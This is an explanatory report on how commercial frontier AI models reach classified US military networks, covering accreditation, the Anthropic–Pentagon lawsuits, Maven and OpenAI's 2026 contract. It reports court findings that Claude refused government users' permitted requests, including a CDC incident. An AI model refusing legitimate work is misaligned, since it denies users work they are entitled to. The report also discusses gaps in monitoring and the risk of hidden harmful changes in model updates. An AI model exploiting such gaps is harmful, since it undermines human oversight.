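# Frontier AI models on classified US military and intelligence networks

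## How a commercial AI model runs on a classified network

Since 2024, US military and intelligence agencies have run commercial AI models on classified networks, which carry secret or top secret information and are kept separate from the public internet. The models are versions of those that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers sell to businesses and the public. They are called frontier models because they are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Agencies want them for work ranging from analyzing foreign intelligence to handling administrative paperwork.

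The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, relies on private companies for these models, often several at once. One company trained the model, another owns the computers it runs on, and a third may have written the software the analyst uses. The extent of that reliance depends partly on contracts and politics, but first on what a model physically is and how the Pentagon approves outside software for its classified networks.

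### Weights, training and inference

An AI model of this kind consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that the developer produces by training. A program feeds text through a neural network, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this over trillions of words. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to decline some requests. For a frontier model, the whole process takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialized chips and produces a set of files.

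Inference is the process of running a finished model. A computer loads the model's weights into the memory of its chips, turns the user's text into numbers, and uses the weights to calculate an answer one word or part of a word at a time. Inference doesn't change the weights, and anyone who has the weight files, the software to run them and enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

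An ordinary customer never receives the model's files. The customer's question travels over the internet to machines that the developer owns or rents, and the answer travels back. This arrangement won't work for a classified network, because the question may itself be secret, so the model has to be installed inside the network. Engineers call a network air-gapped when it has no connection to outside networks and software and data enter only by a controlled transfer. An air-gapped network can still span many sites. SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret information, links bases and data centres in many places and can host cloud services, but it has no connection to the internet.

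The same isolation cuts the developer off from its model. On its public service, a developer can watch for misuse, close an account or replace the model overnight. On an isolated network, the model stays at the delivered version until someone brings in a new one, and the records of its use stay inside the network. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling on Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that the company has no access to its model once the model runs in a national security system. Isolation also limits capacity, because a classified network has only the chips already installed there, whereas a commercial cloud can spread heavy demand across many data centres.

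### Impact Levels

The Pentagon grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold and the damage that losing or corrupting that data would do. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, defines four grades, called Impact Levels and numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6, in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

| Level | Data | Example | Who may share the machines |
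|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Unclassified, public or of low sensitivity | A public military website | Any customer, including the public |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which law or policy obliges agencies to safeguard | A service member's medical record | Mostly government bodies and their contractors |
| IL5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified data of national security systems | Unclassified data from a system used to command forces | Federal bodies, on hardware physically apart from other customers |
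| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | A war plan classified Secret | Federal bodies, on dedicated infrastructure reached through SIPRNet |

Most Pentagon staff encounter AI at IL5, a level for unclassified work, through the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon opened it to all its military and civilian personnel in December 2025. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* gives the Pentagon's own count of more than 1.3 million users in the first five months.

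The biggest step is from IL5 to IL6. An IL6 service has to run on dedicated infrastructure, including the systems the provider uses to manage it, in a building approved for classified work. For that reason, only a provider under contract to a federal department can offer one, and DISA does not regard it as commercially available. Yet DISA expects the equipment to be "an exact or close copy" of the provider's commercial cloud, so a developer whose model already runs on that cloud should have much less to rebuild for the secret one.

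Officials and companies also speak of Impact Level 7, but the public rules stop at IL6. DISA's January 2025 guide doesn't include IL7, and DISA leaves missions above Secret to other Pentagon policies. The companion *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2025), which DISA issued that August, also stops at IL6. An early version of the cloud guide had a section headed "Beyond Level 6", but DISA removed it in March 2016 "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to its *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide Revision History* (2016).

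The Pentagon still used the IL7 label in May 2026, when it announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on "IL6 and IL7" networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls IL7 "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", while DefenseScoop describes it as the level for top secret and other highly sensitive information. Outsiders can look up what a provider must do to reach IL6, but DISA's cloud guides list no requirements for IL7, so outsiders can learn little from a company's statement that its model is approved at IL7, except that the data are more secret.

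### The route onto the network

Four parties usually take part: the developer makes the model, the cloud provider owns and runs the machines, the integrator builds the software through which people use the model, and the agency uses it in its work. In the Pentagon, the responsible person on the agency's side is the "mission owner", whom DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide Overview* (2025) defines as a program manager who sets up cloud services for a military component. One company can have more than one of these roles, as Google does when it supplies both a model and a cloud.

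A company first needs security clearances, because its own employees will handle secrets. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon office that vets contractors, decides whether to grant the company a facility clearance, which allows it to hold classified information. Individual employees then need their own clearances. DISA's rules require a provider offering a cloud at IL6 to have a facility clearance and cleared managers, up to the top of the corporation, or to show that it can obtain them. Its administrators need at least a Secret clearance, and a deeper investigation if their work could affect the whole government. Cleaners with access to the server room also need an investigation or an escort.

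This process is slow. Anthropic obtained its Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Frontier developers release new models far more often than that, so a company going through the process for the first time will probably have a newer model by the time it finishes.

The model also needs somewhere to run. A few cloud providers have already built regions, or groups of data centres, for classified data, and a developer can use one instead of building its own. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, the company's version, Azure Government Secret, has three regions more than 500 miles apart, is operated by cleared US citizens and connects directly to SIPRNet. Amazon Web Services has a Secret Region for the same purpose. DISA allows an IL6 cloud either on military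 property or in a commercial facility with the right approval, and several agencies may share it with only software separating their data.

Someone then has to move the weights across the gap. Generally, either a cleared person carries software into a secret network on a disk or drive, or a guarded gateway inspects it and lets it through. The DoW CIO, the Pentagon's chief information officer, lists a separate instruction for such transfers between networks, DoWI 8540.01. Bringing files in is easier to approve than taking anything out because no secrets leave, but incoming files might contain something harmful. A checksum, a short number computed from the files at both ends, can show that they arrived unchanged. Scanners can examine the code that comes with the weights, but nobody can tell how the model will behave by reading a trillion numbers. Every new version has to go through the same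 transfer.

Government testing at this stage is mostly about the security of the service. For a commercially run IL6 cloud outside military property, DISA has an accredited outside assessor check the cloud against a long list of controls. The list starts with the strictest baseline of FedRAMP, the civilian government's programme for approving cloud services, and adds the requirements for classified systems. DISA and the vetting agency then review the assessor's report together. A developer that sells its model as a finished service on another company's cloud inherits that cloud's approvals but still needs its own assessment. These controls protect the confidentiality and integrity of data. An agency that wants to know whether a model's answers are right, or how often it refuses legitimate requests, has to run other tests.

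Authorization has two steps. DISA first grants a provisional authorization, a finding that a particular cloud service is safe enough for data at a given level. It applies to the service, not the company. The agency's authorizing official then decides whether to accept the risk of using the service for a particular mission and, if so, signs an authority to operate for that use. DISA requires that signature before operational use, and at IL6 the mission owner must also get approval to connect to SIPRNet. A provider can use one provisional authorization with many agencies, which is why AWS describes its own as a "reusable certification".

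Months may separate a signed agreement, a provisional authorization and a working system. When the eight agreements became public, DefenseScoop could not determine whether all the companies had full authorization for classified networks, and Breaking Defense noted that the Pentagon had given no date for the models' arrival.

Even a fully approved model is of little use alone, since it takes in text and images and returns text. The integrator's software fetches the reports and sensor data needed to answer a question, checks that the user is allowed to see them, passes them to the model and displays the reply on the screen where the analyst already works. According to Breaking Defense, Anthropic's model Claude reached classified users this way, as part of the Maven toolkit made by the software company Palantir. In such cases, the analyst may not deal directly with the developer, whose contract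 may be with the integrator instead of the agency.

### Four questions for every case

Deployments that sound similar in press releases can differ in where the model's weights are stored, whose computers run it, who can change it or shut it off, and how soon the military could replace it. Public information on these points comes mostly from the United States and is incomplete even there. It consists of court filings, procurement rules, company announcements, and news reports that rely on unnamed officials.

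The model's weights may be stored in a cloud provider's classified region, on hardware in a military data centre, or, for unclassified work, in a commercial cloud reserved for government. Their location determines who could steal them and who would still have a working copy if the developer and the Pentagon had a dispute. Whether the holder has the right to use that copy depends on the contract.

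DISA distinguishes clouds that a company owns and operates, which can be on a military base, from clouds that the government owns and a contractor runs. If a company owns the cloud, the Pentagon may have only a contract to use the model and the computers, without owning either.

The developer, the cloud provider, the agency and DISA each have some control over changing the model or shutting it down. The developer can withhold the next version but cannot alter the one already running on an isolated network. The cloud provider's administrators keep the machines running, and what else they control depends on what the agency buys. DISA makes the provider responsible for the application when the agency buys a finished service, but only for the physical hardware when the agency rents computing power and installs the software itself. The agency can stop using the model at any time. DISA can revoke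 a provisional authorization, which it calls "an extreme measure". A service built on another company's cloud may lose its approval if that cloud loses its own.

Existing rules protect the government's data if a provider fails or is sold, but they don't ensure that a replacement model is available. DISA requires mission owners to be able to move their data out of a commercial cloud at any time, for example if the provider goes bankrupt, and wants six months' notice before a provider changes hands. If a rival's model already runs in the same classified region with its approvals in place, switching might mean changing a setting and then finding out which prompts and procedures no longer work. Otherwise, the new provider has to complete the whole process of getting its model onto the network, including obtaining clearances.

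These answers bear on whether developers' weights and computing power have become strategic infrastructure, meaning assets that the armed forces depend on and cannot quickly replace, that the state protects or controls for that reason, and that an adversary would gain by stealing or destroying. Even a model that every headquarters consults daily would not qualify if the Pentagon could replace it with a competitor's within a week, though the group of companies able to supply such models might still qualify.

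Weights also fit the definition less well than a port or a satellite does, because they can exist in many copies. Destroying one copy does little harm if the developer keeps another. Someone who steals a copy gets the entire product of the training, even though the owner's copy is untouched. A data centre can't be carried off, but one that burns down may take years to rebuild.

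## Claude through Palantir and Amazon Web Services

Anthropic put its Claude models on classified US networks through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Palantir sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. AWS rents out computing power, some of it in data centres that the government has approved for secret information. The partnership became public in November 2024. Fifteen months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and that the Pentagon and other agencies were using Claude extensively.

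### The November 2024 partnership

According to a joint press release from Anthropic and Palantir on 7 November, Anthropic supplied the Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 models. Palantir supplied its AI Platform (AIP), which connects a language model to an organization's own data, and a hosting environment accredited by DISA for IL6, the level for information up to Secret. AWS supplied SageMaker, its service for running machine-learning models, and supported Palantir's environment, presumably with machines in its Secret Region. Claude had become available in AIP on AWS earlier that month.

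Palantir's AIP sends an analyst's question, with the relevant reports, to a copy of Anthropic's Claude that Amazon's SageMaker keeps running. AIP then displays the answer or uses it to start another step, such as a database search. This process doesn't require a machine that Anthropic owns or a connection to the company.

The companies said the IL6 accreditation belonged to Palantir and AWS, which were among the few that had one. Claude therefore became part of an environment that DISA had already examined, and Anthropic didn't have to build a secret cloud first. Anthropic had already put some Claude models on GovCloud, AWS's service for US government work, that summer, according to *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*.

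The companies expected US intelligence and military agencies to use Claude to work through large volumes of data, find patterns, review and prepare documents, and make decisions under time pressure "while preserving their decision-making authorities". Most of this is desk work with text, much like what businesses already did with Claude. Because an IL6 environment can hold data only up to Secret, the service as announced could not have handled the many intelligence materials that are Top Secret.

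Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, cited a large American insurer as an example of the benefit. The insurer had used AIP and Claude to run 78 AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task in several steps, and had cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. This is decent evidence that the combination can handle a long procedure full of documents, but weaker evidence about intelligence work, where reports may be incomplete or deliberately misleading and nobody may learn for years whether an answer was right. The companies gave no price or number of users and named no agency.

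### Approvals in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic sued the Pentagon in two courts in March 2026. In one case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the other, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, wrote in an April 2026 order that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", a phrase that could cover logistics and planning as well as combat. The order appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

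From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic adapted for national security customers, partly to make them refuse classified material less often. The Pentagon accessed these models, too, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys for the civilian government, authorized Claude for unclassified work at IL4 and IL5 and at FedRAMP High, the strictest civilian baseline. Claude had already been running at IL6, a higher level, since November 2024, but in an environment accredited in Palantir's name. The 2025 authorization seems to have been for Claude itself. It also made it possible to offer Claude to the much larger number of staff who never use a classified network.

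Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting, is a third kind of approval because it covers the company rather than a particular model. The California court did not give a date for the clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon added a direct agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to the existing route through Palantir.

### What Anthropic can do after delivery

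The lawsuits also produced the fullest public account of a developer's access to a model on a military system. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets it exclude a supplier. One of its reasons was that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic answered with sworn declarations from its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan.

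By their account, which the California court adopted, Anthropic's part in a deployment ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. The cloud providers and the Pentagon then run security tests and evaluate the model before they approve it for operational use. The evaluators write prompts that resemble real tasks, and compare the model's behaviour with that of baseline models and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

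A model in service doesn't degrade or change on its own, and Anthropic can't patch it the way a software company patches a program. To change the model's behaviour, the company has to train a new one, which goes through the same tests and approval and then replaces the old one completely.

Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. On its commercial service, automatic safeguards can detect what the company considers harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a reduced version that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot access the scores, and the safeguard cannot block an answer or affect the model. The remaining restriction is the usage policy, the contract terms on what customers may not do with Claude. The court found that Anthropic cannot technically enforce those terms on Pentagon systems or directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

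All of this evidence comes from Anthropic. The court did not inspect a classified system, and no outside expert described one. The account is more credible because the government mostly did not dispute it in California, though it had both the motive and the access to do so.

| Anthropic's account of a deployed model | The government's response in California |
|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model | Gave no contrary evidence, and called real-time access "not DoW's true concern" |
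| The model is static, and a new version replaces it whole | Gave no contrary evidence |
| Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts | Gave no contrary evidence |
| Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each version before use | Relied on Anthropic's description in its own argument |
| The Pentagon controls when a new version goes into service | Did not contest it |

The government's argument changed substantially during the case. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in a declaration on 17 March 2026 that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he filed a second declaration that discussed only the risk in model updates. By the August ruling, the government was arguing that Anthropic might deliver a new version with something harmful hidden in it.

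The facts were less settled in Washington. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), from April, repeats that the company has "no back door or remote kill switch". But it also responds to a newer declaration in which Michael listed ways that Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery. One disputed point was the role of Anthropic engineers with security clearances. The company's lawyers replied that only the Pentagon could give these engineers access to a deployed model, and that they would work under its oversight. So "no access" means that Anthropic has no access of its own, though its employees may still work on a deployed model if the Pentagon allows it.

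At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas told the lawyers to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time" and turned to the Pentagon's worry that the model is unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The majority's September ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), rests partly on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks before delivering it, and the effects of that training remain in the delivered weights. Katsas wrote that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion".

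At least one of those refusals seems to have had nothing to do with a classified network. The California court described a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Still, a refusal that Anthropic trained into a model will occur on any network, whether or not the company can connect to it.

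The majority also answered the argument that a developer cannot control a static model. It held that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Models improve quickly, so an agency that wants to keep up must keep accepting new ones, each shaped by its developer's latest decisions. The two courts applied different statutes, and their descriptions of the technology are compatible, because Anthropic has no control over the copy in service but a great deal of influence over the next one.

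How much that influence should worry the Pentagon depends on how well its tests can catch harmful changes. In California the government produced no evidence that its tests would miss such a change, and it reported no sign of tampering from its own audit of the Anthropic technology it already had. But tests only sample a model's behaviour, and even a very large set of prompts cannot rule out a response that only a rare input would trigger. The government conceded that Claude is no more opaque than any other company's model, so this opacity is a reason for caution about all of them.

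The September ruling may not be final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The Maven Smart System

Claude's best-known deployment on classified networks is in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which Breaking Defense identified as Claude's route to classified users. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video, because the drones recorded far more than analysts could watch. It has since grown into a system that headquarters use to follow a battle and choose targets.

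Maven combines satellite images, drone video, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly units on one map. Image-recognition models mark things that may matter, such as a vehicle or a missile launcher. A user can open a mark, compare it with other intelligence and propose it as a target. The proposal then goes to the people who decide whether to strike and with which weapon. Staff used to do much of this by copying information from one program to another, so the system can save a lot of time even in steps that don't use AI.

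The image-recognition models are separate from Claude and older than it. A language model is useful where the material is text or where a user would otherwise have to operate several tools by hand. It can summarize a month of reports about one site, find mentions of the same unit under different names, turn a question in plain English into a database search, or draft the written case for a proposed target. These are possible uses in such a system, and they fit the tasks that Anthropic and Palantir advertised in 2024. Amodei gave intelligence analysis and "modeling and simulation" as actual uses of Claude in national security work, but did not tie either to Maven. The California court did not discuss Maven.

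The two kinds of model also fail differently. If image recognition mistakes a lorry for a launcher, an analyst can check the picture. But if a language model leaves the one contrary report out of its summary, the analyst won't notice unless they go back to the original reports, which the summary was meant to save them from reading in full. The person making the final decision can therefore still depend heavily on what the model selected.

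In the workflow above, Claude would contribute to what people read before they decide, whereas an autonomous weapon would choose its own targets. The D.C. Circuit described how Claude could, in principle, identify a target, determine that the conditions for an attack were satisfied and launch the strike by itself. The court was not describing Maven, and Anthropic's usage policy prohibited such use.

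### Use in military operations

Official sources confirm that Claude was part of warfighting systems, but they say little about what it did there. The clearest statement is in the memorandum that Michael wrote in March 2026 to justify the designation. He complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology "in our warfighting systems" during active military operations, under a contract between Anthropic and one of the Pentagon's prime contractors. Michael was arguing against the company, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the Pentagon's reliance on a product he wanted removed.

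Press reports connect Claude with one operation, the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the appeals court's opinion, Anthropic put into the court record media reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the raid. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. The California court discussed an Anthropic executive's question about an operation but didn't name the operation or say what Claude had contributed to it. A "role" could mean summarizing background reports weeks beforehand or, much more significantly, helping staff on the night of the raid.

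The official confirmation is less specific for the 2026 war with Iran. The US military acknowledged using "advanced AI tools" and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. That phrase could refer to image recognition, language models from several companies, or software unrelated to Maven.

Claude could still have been running on military systems during the war. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the break with Anthropic on 27 February, he required the company to keep providing its services for up to six months. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave military organizations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On 8 April, when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, the judges noted that the country was in "an active military conflict". These dates don't show which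 headquarters used the model or for what.

The public does not know whether Claude played a part in any particular strike. An investigator would need records of what staff asked, what Claude replied and which answers were used in a decision. Any such records would be on the classified network. Anthropic could not find out from its own data, because it cannot see the prompts. The Pentagon might be able to, and perhaps Palantir, depending on what the software keeps. Even with complete records, if Claude summarized twenty reports and an officer later approved a target that appeared in two of them, people could reasonably disagree about whether Claude had contributed to the strike.

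### Weights, machines, control and replacement

In the 2024 arrangement, Claude's weights were stored in Palantir's IL6 environment, on infrastructure that AWS supported. The public documents don't show who could copy the files, or whether the Pentagon held a copy that it could have moved to other machines. Anthropic could not access the environment to delete the weights. A running copy would have kept working without Anthropic's involvement, so Hegseth's demand for six more months of "services" is a little puzzling. He may have wanted technical support, new versions or the legal right to keep using the model.

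AWS and Palantir hosted Claude for the military, and Anthropic did not own the machines or provide any of the hosting. AWS is also a large shareholder in Anthropic, which disclosed in its April brief that AWS and Google each own at least 10% of its stock.

The Pentagon decided which version of Claude went into service and could stop using it at any time. Palantir and AWS, which hosted the model, could presumably have interrupted the service, although the lawsuits concerned only Anthropic's powers. Anthropic decided what each new version would be trained to do and whether to supply it at all. It could also set contract terms, but it had to rely on the Pentagon and its contractors to follow them.

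Several civilian agencies dropped Claude almost at once after the president's order of 27 February 2026. The General Services Administration immediately suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. Government lawyers later described such agencies as "choosing amongst optional AI models". One of Anthropic's partners moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model. Agencies and contractors could drop Claude quickly where it was one of several available models or a component behind a standard interface, though switching a model off is easier than showing that another does the job as well.

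The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to replace Claude with other models. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors to choose from, but in the same meeting he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to use emergency powers to compel the company to supply it. The deadline was probably long partly because the Pentagon is large and many contractors had built Claude into their products. It may also reflect systems like Maven, where a new model has to work with the existing prompts, tools and procedures before anyone relies on it in a war. Officials set the deadline at the start, so it shows how long they thought the work might take, not how long it took to move Maven to other models.

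## OpenAI's route to classified networks

OpenAI signed an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth broke with Anthropic. Its models had already reached isolated government systems in 2024 and 2025, but Microsoft or a federal laboratory owned the machines. Under the 2026 agreement, OpenAI dealt with the Pentagon directly, and it said it would keep more control over its models than Anthropic had kept.

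### From a ban to two isolated deployments

Until January 2024, OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" use, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. OpenAI then deleted that phrase but kept a rule against developing or using weapons. A company official told Breaking Defense (2025) that this rule still applied in June 2025. The change allowed the large part of military work that involves no weapon, such as paperwork, logistics and cyber defence. It is less clear how the remaining rule applied to an analyst whose summary ends up in a strike plan.

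In May 2024 Microsoft said it had deployed a language model, disconnected from the internet, for US intelligence agencies to use on top secret information. A senior Microsoft executive told Bloomberg's Katrina Manson (2024) that it was the first major language model to run in full isolation. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the model was based on OpenAI's GPT-4 and that Microsoft had overhauled an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa for it. Microsoft already sold OpenAI's models through its cloud, so OpenAI didn't need its own classified facility.

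Microsoft's announcement came six months before Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Amodei's statement that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified networks can still be true, because Microsoft, rather than OpenAI, put GPT-4 there. An announcement that a model is available also doesn't mean an agency has approved it for daily work.

The second deployment was at Los Alamos, one of three US nuclear weapons laboratories. OpenAI had agreed to work with Microsoft to install an OpenAI reasoning model on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before answering. Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share the model. By August 2025 Venado had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The model ran on Venado's Nvidia chips,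 so a copy of the o3 weights must have been on a government computer.

### OpenAI for Government

In June 2025, OpenAI combined its public-sector work into a programme called OpenAI for Government (OpenAI, 2025). The programme offered agencies ChatGPT in secure environments, hands-on support, advance information about upcoming products and, "on a limited basis", custom models for national security. Its first new partnership was a Pentagon pilot worth up to $200 million, one of four prototype contracts the Pentagon signed with AI developers that summer.

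OpenAI described the pilot as mostly administrative: helping service members get health care, examining data on programmes and purchases, and supporting cyber defence. The Pentagon's announcement, reproduced in HigherGov's procurement record *HQ08832590012*, also mentioned "warfighting". The broader description turned out to matter more, because the February 2026 agreement expanded this contract.

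### The agreement of February 2026

The day after signing, OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which quoted a few paragraphs of the contract. When The Intercept (2026) asked for more of the contract in March, an OpenAI spokesperson sent links to earlier statements by the chief executive, Sam Altman. The Intercept later obtained a heavily redacted contract amendment, dated 27 February, through a freedom of information lawsuit.

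OpenAI listed three "red lines", or uses it would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. It said it had explained its position to the Pentagon and had asked that other developers get the same terms. It also said it had stayed out of classified contracts until then because its safeguards weren't ready. That explanation fits its dealings with the Pentagon better than its work with Los Alamos, where o3 was already running on a classified network.

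The main technical restriction is that the model runs only in the cloud. OpenAI does not supply it for "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, such as one inside a drone. It also keeps "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack, the filters and checks around the model. These include classifiers, programs that can flag or block prompts or answers that seem to break a rule. OpenAI said it would run and update the classifiers itself and could use them to verify independently that nobody had crossed its red lines.

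On 17 March OpenAI announced that it would sell its models to defense and other government agencies through Amazon's cloud, for classified and unclassified work. Sriram (2026), in *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit*, reported that the deal would support OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI had earlier changed its terms with Microsoft so that it could use rival clouds for national security customers. Amazon had also supported the classified deployment of Claude, which OpenAI was replacing.

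OpenAI also promised that engineers with security clearances would work alongside government staff, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". (Alignment researchers study how to make a model behave as its developer intends.) The released amendment confirms the part about engineers. It provides for OpenAI engineers to help government employees install and use the system, including in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a particular function.

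The contract wording that OpenAI published is narrower than its list of red lines, because nearly every limit comes with a condition.

| Subject | Limit in the published wording | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| General use | The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes" | Consistent with law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols |
| Autonomous weapons | The system will not direct them independently | Applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
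| High-stakes decisions | The system will not take them over | Applies where the same authorities require a human to approve |
| Intelligence work | No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information | Read together with the surveillance laws and directives that the contract cites |
| Domestic law enforcement | No use | Except as allowed by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other law |

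The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. That section may well determine whether OpenAI has a contractual right to control the safety stack or only controls it because of how the service currently works. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received about Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified agreements, so this may not reflect a real difference between the contracts.

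### The revision after signing

Critics attacked the surveillance wording at once, and some of OpenAI's own staff had doubts about it. According to The Decoder, Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, thought the first version left too many questions open, especially about new kinds of surveillance that AI makes possible. In an internal memo quoted by Fortune (2026), Altman wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed" to get the agreement out and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

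On 2 March OpenAI published two more sentences of its agreement with the Pentagon. The first bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, consistent with applicable laws. In the second, the Pentagon states that it understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data that it buys. The earlier version had protected only "private information", which arguably excluded data sold by brokers. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement.

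The next day, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited an Axios report that the parties had not yet formally signed the revision. The amendment The Intercept obtained predates the new wording by three days, so it can't show whether the two sentences entered the contract in that form. An OpenAI spokesperson later told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines.

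### What existing law forbids

Critics mainly argue that a promise to obey the law adds little if the law permits what people are worried about. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, made this point to Fortune (2026) about the government buying Americans' data from commercial brokers, which current law does not prohibit. The data can include a phone's movements over several years. A person would need a long time to search millions of these records for patterns, but a language model connected to the right tools could do it quickly.

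The March wording deals with bought data directly, but Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, found two gaps in it. The first is the word "intentionally". US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of those users were Americans, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans and could still say it wasn't looking for them. The second is the word "surveillance", which the government has long argued covers collecting data but not searching data it already has. Searching is what a language model would do. The March wording also mentions "use" of bought data, which supports OpenAI's reading, but the cited laws generally don't define "tracking" or "monitoring".

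Laperruque also pointed out that the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, one of the laws the contract cites as a limit. The NSA, which ran that programme, is outside this agreement, but Laperruque asked whether its staff could use the system through a joint task force or ask another part of the Pentagon to run a search for them.

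The wording on weapons has a similar weakness. It cites Pentagon directive 3000.09, which regulates autonomous weapons but doesn't ban them, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies this objection to the whole agreement, arguing that the laws have wide loopholes and that the Pentagon can change many of the remaining rules whenever it likes.

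OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The essay argues that contracts don't usually work that way. The published text supports OpenAI in one place, where it cites the weapons directive by its date, 25 January 2023. Elsewhere it refers to "applicable" law and directives without a date, which most readers would take to mean whatever applies at the time. An unpublished clause could settle the matter. But even if the contract does refer only to the law as of February 2026, that would not address Jain's complaint, which was about what the law already allowed.

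The parties could have agreed on stricter terms. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that a contractor can restrict how the government uses its product, and that how much it can restrict depends on the type of purchase and the negotiation. Laperruque was perplexed that the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI two of the limits it had just refused Anthropic. The simplest explanation is that the Pentagon gives up very little by accepting limits that follow existing law.

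### Whether safeguards and staff can do more

OpenAI's better argument is that the contract is only one layer of protection. Jessica Tillipman (2026), a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, argues that OpenAI's control of the cloud deployment and the safety systems may restrict the Pentagon more in practice than the contract terms Anthropic wanted. A filter can block a request immediately, but enforcing a contract term requires someone to discover the breach and be willing to fight over it.

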